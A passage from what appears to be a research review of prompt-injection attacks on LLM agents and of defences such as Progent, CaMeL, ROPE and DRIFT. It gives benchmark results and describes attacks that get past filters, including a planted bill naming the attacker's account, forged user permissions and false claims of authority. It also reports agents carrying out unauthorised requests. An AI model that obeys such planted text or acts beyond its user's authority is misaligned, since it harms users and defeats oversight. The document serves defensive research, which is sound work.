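| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent stopped most of the attacks, and the adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one. The researchers suspect that the wording meant to persuade the policy model made the injection less persuasive to the agent. If so, the adaptive attack's low success rate is due as much to its weaker injection as to Progent's defence.

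The workspace results show why a test needs an undefended baseline. The attack success rate there was 0% with Progent, but it was also 0% with no defence. The researchers confirmed that the agent had read the planted text and carried on answering the user's question. Progent therefore had nothing to stop, yet the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it.

Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Task completion fell much more than the Progent paper reported, or than AutoDojo found on the same kind of task. A 7-billion-parameter model probably writes worse policies than GPT-4o, which both of those studies used to write them.

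Narisetty and colleagues describe their result as one small data point. They tried one hand-made attack on one weak model, and left out the travel environment because the agent got stuck in long loops there. They didn't try attacks optimised by an algorithm with access to the model's internals, or attacks that used only actions the policy already allowed. LaunchSafe builds security tools for agents on the same principle as Progent, so it benefits from a result in Progent's favour, though the researchers report Progent's drawbacks prominently.

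### AgentDyn and open-ended tasks

Few of AgentDojo's tasks require an agent to change its plan, so Li, Wen and colleagues published AgentDyn in February 2026 to test whether defences remain usable when every task requires it. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, and pairing them with attacker goals produces 560 security cases. Tasks average 7.1 steps across about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and usually one application in AgentDojo.

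Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, when the agent makes a payment of more than $500, the bank replies that it has emailed a verification code. The agent then has to find the code in the inbox and enter it. A plan based only on the user's request would not include these steps, and a filter that removes every instruction would remove the bank's message.

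The researchers tested ten defences with a static attack. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a separate model trained to resist injections.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
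| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the defences with low attack success completed very few tasks. CaMeL completed none with any of the twelve models tested, so its attack success rate of zero is no evidence of security here. An agent that makes no progress may never reach the point where an attack could work. Tool Filter, which uses a model to select the tools a task needs at the start and removes the rest, often removed tools that the agent needed later.

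Li and colleagues found that Progent struggled to set the right permissions when there were many tools. Its mistakes built up over long tasks until it had blocked almost every useful tool. In AutoDojo's tests on AgentDyn, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed only 6.7% of tasks under Progent. Yet 15.2% of static attacks and 12.7% of adaptive ones succeeded, so a policy can evidently block legitimate work without stopping every attack.

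These results may exaggerate the problem for some designs. The researchers told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, a fallback that several designs rely on. CaMeL also needs policies written for each environment, and AutoDojo didn't test it on AgentDyn because of the work involved. But in AutoDojo's tests, ROPE completed nearly as many AgentDyn tasks as an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, so some designs that restrict actions can still handle open-ended tasks.

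Li and colleagues suggest that training the model may be a more practical defence, because Meta SecAlign combined high utility with fairly low attack success. The evidence is thin, since training lowered the attack success rate by only about three percentage points from the base model's 11.9%. Most of Meta SecAlign's advantage came from completing far more tasks. Nasr and colleagues had also already broken a version of it.

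AgentDyn acknowledges that it tests usefulness better than security. Its attack template succeeded only 0.9% of the time against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.0% against GPT-5.1. The paper's hand-designed adaptive attacks raised these rates to 3.0% and 5.6%. The paper concludes that research on attacks has fallen behind research on defences.

### Sound enforcement and correct policies

An attack on a design like Progent can succeed either because the code failed to enforce the policy or because the policy allowed something it shouldn't have. *Only What You've Signed up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by testing the same enforcement with different policies.

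CoDA runs on diffusion language models, which refine their whole output over several steps instead of writing it one word at a time. At each step, CoDA blocks forbidden values in sensitive places, such as the name of a tool or the recipient of a message. The policy that forbids these values is fixed before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written.

An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts at each AgentDojo scenario. No attack succeeded in any of the four environments, on either of two models, when people had checked and revised the policies. When a language model had written the policies in one go from the user's request, the attacker succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios but none of the others. The enforcement was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the policies.

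This is good evidence that writing the policy is the weaker part, at least for agents built this way. The 0% result also means less in practice, because people revised the checked policies over several rounds for each task, which nobody would do for every request a user types. But the researchers hadn't tuned their instructions to the policy-writing models, so automatic policies could probably improve.

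### What is proved and what is only tested

Proofs support some of the claims for these defences, such as Progent's limit on expanding permissions and ROPE's limit on where sensitive values can come from. These results hold equally against adaptive and static attackers because they don't depend on the attacker's wording. CaMeL's checks don't depend on wording either, which explains why AutoDojo's attacks had so little effect on it.

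But each proof has conditions. ROPE's proof, for example, doesn't cover malicious tools. Only tests can show how often a model writes a suitable policy, how many tasks the agent can still complete, or how much harm an attacker can do with permitted actions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that several data flows may be dangerous together even if CaMeL's policy allows each one.

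An adaptive test of a deterministic defence therefore needs to do more than reword the injection. Narisetty and colleagues propose an attacker who knows the policy and can go after each part the guarantee depends on:

- the labels, if an attacker can influence where a piece of text seems to come from
- the person who approves exceptions
- the side channels that the checks don't cover
- the enforcement itself, with attacks optimised against the deployed monitor

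Their own limitations suggest adding attacks that use only the agent's permitted actions. The CoDA results suggest testing with both checked policies and policies produced as they would be in a real deployment, so that testers can trace a failure to its cause.

The attacks also have to work on the undefended agent, or a low attack success rate isn't evidence that the defence works. The tasks should include open-ended ones like AgentDyn's. Narisetty and colleagues propose measuring how often the defence asks the user for approval and how much computing it adds, along with attack success and completed tasks. Where possible, testers should use the original defence rather than an adaptation like those Nguyen and colleagues tested.

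None of the published tests of CaMeL, Progent or ROPE described here meets all of these conditions. AutoDojo's attacker doesn't know which defence it faces, LaunchSafe tried a single adaptive attack, and AgentDyn's main results come from a static template. Narisetty and colleagues think deterministic checks will probably be harder to beat than filters, because fooling a classifier isn't enough and the attacker has to achieve something the policy permits. They next plan to test whether an attack can succeed using only actions the agent is already allowed to take.

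## When the task depends on untrusted content

An attacker limited to an agent's permitted actions has the most influence when the user asks the agent to act on text an outsider wrote. If the user says "Pay this bill," whoever wrote the bill chooses the amount and the account number. If the user says "Do the tasks on this list," whoever wrote the list even chooses which actions the agent takes. The agent can't ignore the outsider's text, because the user wants it to follow that text at least partly.

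### How much the user leaves open

For AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by hand into three classes:

- **Fully specified:** the request gives the action and all its details, such as changing the user's address to one stated in the request.
- **Parameters open:** the request names the action, but the agent has to find some details elsewhere, as when it pays a bill stored in a file.
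- **Action open:** the request doesn't say what to do, as when the user asks for everything on a to-do list at a web address.

The table shows how often AgentDojo's static attack succeeded in each class when the agent had no defence.

| Model | Action open | Parameters open | Fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.5% | 63.9% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 54.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 45.8% | 25.2% | 13.4% |
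| GPT-5.4-mini | 25.0% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The attack succeeded more often when the user's request left more open, on every model where it succeeded with any regularity. But the action-open figures come from only four tasks, with 24 attack cases. The classes are also spread unevenly across AgentDojo's environments. The travel environment has no action-open tasks and supplies 91 of the 127 fully specified cases, and attacks there generally succeeded less often. Some of the gap may therefore come from the environment rather than the wording of the request.

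Results are less consistent on AgentDyn, which has 12 action-open tasks. Fully specified tasks were still by far the safest overall, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded more often with open parameters (68.3%) than with an open action (57.0%). In AgentDyn's daily-life environment, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded more than 66% of the time in every task class. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents in this environment make similar tool calls whatever the request, so they encounter the planted text equally often.

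Filters do especially badly on action-open tasks. In one AutoDojo run, the user asked the agent to pay a December bill in which an attacker had planted text. PIGuard removed almost all of the static attack. The adaptive version had no sentence that read like an instruction. It looked like part of the bill and named the attacker's account as the payee, and PIGuard let it through. The agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill. Across all the cases on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks beat PIGuard 54.2% of the time on action-open tasks and 17.3% on fully specified ones.

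Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success on AgentDojo at or below 11% in every class on all five models, except that adaptive attacks beat Progent in five of 24 action-open cases (20.8%) on DeepSeek v4 Flash. On many action-open tasks, Progent and DRIFT gave the agent only tools that read data. This blocks a payment the attacker requests, but it would also block a payment that was really on the user's list.

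### Injection defined by authority

The fake bill contains no instruction, so it is hard to describe as an instruction hidden in data. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Amazon proposed a definition that doesn't depend on wording. They count content as an attack when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine.

Others had already defined injection by authority, but mostly for commands. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes indirect injection as an agent acting on a command from an unauthenticated source. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) adds the condition that the action doesn't serve the user's aim. If a user asks a kitchen agent to follow a recipe, the recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source, but the user wants the agent to follow it.

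Zhang and colleagues extend the idea from commands to anything that could sway a decision, including false facts, invented rules and warnings about what will happen. In their main example, a user asks an agent to resolve a refund dispute over a damaged item and says that the platform's order record determines the amount. Under that record, the refund is $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence they submit. The buyer may submit evidence of damage but has no authority over the amount, so the claim is an attack even if the buyer never tells the agent to do anything.

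Suppose the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave for wanting a refund. The buyer is the right source for that answer, so a false story about the damage would be misinformation rather than injection. The agent would normally need independent evidence to tell that the story was false.

This definition suits tasks that depend on outside text better than a ban on following such text would. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) makes the same distinction: a web page's author may decide what the page contains, but this doesn't give them the right to redefine the user's task. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a defence of the same name that would let outside text help the agent complete a task but not change the task itself.

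The hard part is knowing who has authority over what. For example, a user who types "sort out this refund" hasn't said whether the order record overrides what the buyer says. People would usually infer this from the buyer's role, but a scaffold needs the answer in a form that code or a model can apply.

### Testing attacks that alter the user's own task

Zhang and colleagues call the refund attack *task tampering*, because the attacker changes the outcome of a task the user wanted rather than adding a new task. They built a benchmark of 90 cases set in a company office, an open-source software project and an online marketplace. Each attacker is an ordinary participant, such as a supplier or buyer, who can write only where that role normally writes. In every case, the user's request identifies the source that settles the disputed decision, so the agent has a way to find the right answer.

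For each case, the researchers wrote attacks that argued for the same harmful result in up to six ways. The table shows the average success rates on five models, first with no defence and then with DRIFT's injection remover.

| What the planted text does | In the refund case | No defence | Injection remover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a goal | Asks for the larger refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Invents a rule | Cites a policy of adding repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
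| Predicts a consequence | Warns that a smaller refund will cause a payment dispute | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Limits the options | Claims the system can't process a smaller sum | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| Reinterprets a value | Says the recorded total leaves out repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| States a false fact | Gives a false authorised total | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Direct requests for the harmful result were among the less effective attacks when there was no defence, and the injection remover stopped most of them. It did much worse on false facts and reinterpretations, which read like ordinary evidence. Benchmarks that mostly test direct requests probably make this kind of defence look better than it is.

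The next table gives the overall results, including attacks that combined several approaches. The last column covers runs with no attack.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| DRIFT | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| DRIFT's injection remover alone | 6.6% | 98.0% |
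| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

CaMeL nearly eliminated the attacks, but some probably failed only because the agent never got far enough to issue a refund or send a message. Progent's small improvement could be due to chance. It came from the office environment, where attack success fell from 14.8% to 6.4% but task completion also fell, from 92.1% to 43.6%. In the other two environments, attacks succeeded slightly more often with Progent than without it.

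The original defences might do better than these results suggest, because the researchers adapted them to their own agent. A persistent attacker might also succeed more often, because the attackers in these tests planted their text once and did not adjust it to the defence.

### Why rules about tools miss these attacks

A rule that lists permitted tools can't stop the false refund, because the correct refund uses the same tool. The agent needs permission to issue a refund in this dispute, and that permission covers both $899.99 and $1,074.99. A limit of $899.99 would stop the attack, but that number isn't in the user's request. The agent finds it only after opening the records, and by then it may also have read the buyer's false claim.

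The logs from two of the models confirm this. These models requested 116 harmful calls under Progent, which blocked eight. The full version of DRIFT blocked three of 57 harmful calls. Every block came from a check on the call's arguments rather than on which tool the agent was using.

Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important argument only from a source with the authority to set it. ROPE and IntentCap already work roughly this way, and ROPE has a rule for values from a source the user named, which here would be the order record. The study tested neither system. Even if they stopped the false refund, they would not prevent all the harm, because in 38 of the 90 cases it was in text the agent wrote, such as an email or a note, and ROPE lets the agent use any source for such text.

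A simpler option is to tell the model which sources to believe. The researchers tried a system message for each environment that ranked its sources, for instance by putting the marketplace's own records above buyers' and sellers' claims. Attack success fell to 8.9%, and the agent completed 99.3% of tasks without an attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, only 2.8% of attacks succeeded. The researchers warn that these results may overstate the benefit elsewhere, because the message stated the same principles they had used to build the cases. The defense also depends on the model to apply the ranking, so it gives no guarantee. Still, it adds almost no overhead, and a developer who can't write down the ranking would also struggle to write a good policy for Progent or ROPE.

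### The impossibility argument

The agent in the refund case can look up the right amount, but agents can't always check what they have read. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that no fixed policy can stop every attack that exploits this without also blocking some legitimate requests.

They start from *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It judges whether information may pass from one party to another by the norms of the setting. A doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, for example, but not to the patient's employer. The theory describes each norm with five parameters, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply them to an agent's actions as well. One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The parameters for that email would be roughly:

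- **Sender:** the colleague who appears to have written the request
- **Receiver:** the person who would get the money
- **Subject:** whoever's data or interests are at stake, here the company's
- **Information type:** the action requested, here a payment
- **Transmission principle:** the condition that makes the action acceptable, here the department head's approval

Many familiar attacks amount to giving a false value for one of these. Text made to look like a system message falsifies the sender, and a made-up approval falsifies the transmission principle. The argument then runs as follows:

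1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about its context, such as whether the department head approved the refund.
2. An agent sometimes has to decide without being able to check those facts.
3. An attacker can assert whatever would make the action appropriate if it were true.
4. The agent then has the same information whether the assertion is true or false.
5. A policy can respond only to the information the agent has, so it must treat the two cases alike.
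6. The agent will therefore either accept some false claims or refuse some true ones.

The attacker can also leave these facts alone and target the agent's judgement instead. An email might say that an important client has been waiting since Monday and that the company could lose the account. A quick reply serves the user if this is true, but an attacker could make the same claim falsely to manipulate the agent.

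An appendix gives the argument as a short proof. It compares a situation in which the action is appropriate with one in which an attacker has produced the same information. If the agent acts on that information with probability *p*, the attack succeeds with probability *p* and the agent wrongly refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. For example, an agent that pays 10% of such refunds will pay 10% of the fraudulent ones and refuse 90% of the genuine ones.

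The proof is sound, but it applies to people as well as AI. A human clerk who received the same email and couldn't phone anyone would face the same choice. The proof also doesn't show how often these situations arise or how much harm each error does. If the agent can hold the refund and ask the user, a wrong refusal may only delay the refund, while a wrong payment may be impossible to recover. Asking has its own weaknesses, but the user may know whether the approval was real.

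### What the experiments found

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian first tested whether existing defences detect false claims of authority. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. Only one email in each pair falsely stated that someone had already authorised the user's assistant to reply. Two versions of the classifier Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores are unsurprising, since the emails contained none of the typical injection phrases the classifiers detect, and nothing in an email shows whether the user gave permission.

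They then gave the emails to an agent whose user had asked only for a summary, so it should not have replied to any of them. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of those that didn't. SecAlign, a version trained to resist injection, replied to even more, at 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim of authority made little difference to either model. The larger problem was that both often did more than the user had asked.

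The strongest attack used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite an email up to 15 times, in three separate runs, until an assistant on the same model sent a reply that its user had not authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The finished emails also worked in 63.3% of attempts against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. The most common method was to forge an earlier message in which the user gave permission.

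This is strong evidence that a model alone can't be trusted to judge authority, but weaker evidence for the impossibility argument. The user's typed words arrive through a separate channel, so the scaffold can already identify them. A policy that accepted permission to send only from that channel would have stopped the forged messages, however convincing they were. It would also ignore genuine permission the user had given in an earlier email, but the agent could look for that email in the user's sent folder.

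Results were less conclusive for attacks that used only persuasion. These attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2, but the attacking model often invented permissions despite instructions not to, so the researchers treat that result as exploratory.

Two further tests had no attacker trying to deceive the agent. In 300 scenarios, a user let an agent handle certain requests from a colleague, who then asked for something outside that permission. With no earlier exchanges, three models carried out 29.9% to 36.2% of the unauthorized requests. After the models had seen several legitimate requests, the rates fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 24% for the other two. A history of ordinary work therefore helps an agent infer what the user meant, but an attacker who took part in it early on could use it to widen what the agent thinks is allowed.

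In the other test, a single email combined a request the agent was allowed to carry out with one it wasn't, such as confirming a deal with an outside company. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added a sentence saying that outside messages needed their approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models' rates fell to zero. This suggests that much of the problem came from unclear permission rather than from claims that nobody could check.

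### Agents that can check a claim

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their argument doesn't apply where the agent can check the claim that matters. Their proof needs two situations that look identical to the agent, and a trusted source that distinguishes them removes the problem. They also say that the theorem doesn't show that such a pair exists in every deployment, and that their argument doesn't make defences futile. The paper's title, with its "may always", is therefore broader than what the proof establishes. They still claim that each method of checking covers only some of what an attacker could assert, and that unverifiable claims will become more common as agents work with less supervision.

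The refund case falls outside the theorem because the order record settles the amount. The other cases in that benchmark also fall outside it, at least for the decision under attack, because each request identifies a source that resolves that decision. Zhang and colleagues chose this design partly because an agent may be unable to verify the context when it has to decide, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had pointed out. The 17.0% attack success rate therefore measures mistakes that a better model or scaffold could avoid.

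An agent can sometimes reject a claim without finding out whether it's true. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) studied coding agents that choose between software packages by reading their publishers' descriptions. In the attack, a publisher falsely states that a rival's package is no longer being developed. Checking this might require knowing the rival's plans, but the agent can check whether the publisher owns the rival's package with one lookup in the registry. A publisher who doesn't own the package has no *standing* to make the claim.

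With no defence, the attack succeeded in all 72 test cases on one agent. It still succeeded in all 72 when the researchers labelled each description as the publisher's own statement, because the agent repeated the label and then relied on the claim. When the scaffold used the standing check to decide which descriptions to alter, it stopped 130 of 131 previously successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. Across 13 other agents, removing the offending sentence reduced the attack success rate from 50.7% to 10.3%.

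The standing check still involves a trade-off, because it would also remove a true warning that a rival's package was abandoned. But it loses little useful information, since publishers seldom write about each other's packages, and it flagged only 0.9% of ordinary pairs. It doesn't catch a publisher's lies about its own package, which the publisher has standing to describe, or planted text that changes how the agent compares packages without mentioning any of them.

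An agent paying a bill cannot always check the details on it. If the supplier is already in the company's records, the agent can take the account number from there, as Trident does, and a false number on the bill has no effect. If the account number appears only on the bill, as in the electricity payment that ROPE refused, the agent has nothing to compare it with. The amount is often harder to check than the account number. A purchase order or meter reading may confirm it, but otherwise a spending limit can only cap the loss.

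### Agents with narrow tasks

The theorem also applies to narrow agents, but may have little practical effect on them. A customer-service bot that can only fetch order links will refuse every refund, including those a customer deserves. In the terms of the proof, all its errors are wrongful refusals. The shop can accept this because it never meant the bot to handle refunds, and a person can deal with them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case for specialised agents therefore still holds, provided the developer can leave out decisions that depend on claims nobody can check.

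A narrow purpose isn't enough if the agent's job is to make decisions that depend on untrusted content. An agent that only approves travel refunds is highly specialised, yet it must decide whether to trust every email that mentions an approval. The company could require managers to record approvals in a system that only they can change, and the agent would check that system and ignore what emails say about approval. It would refuse a genuine refund if the manager had forgotten to record the approval, but the employee could fix that by asking the manager.

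The same approach works for some open-ended requests. If only the user can edit a to-do list, the scaffold can treat its contents as the user's own instructions, apart from anything pasted from elsewhere. If colleagues can add tasks, the scaffold can record who added each one and limit what each person may ask for. If anyone on the internet can edit the list, "do the tasks on this list" gives strangers the user's authority. The scaffold then has no way to identify the tasks the user wanted until the user says more about what the agent may do.
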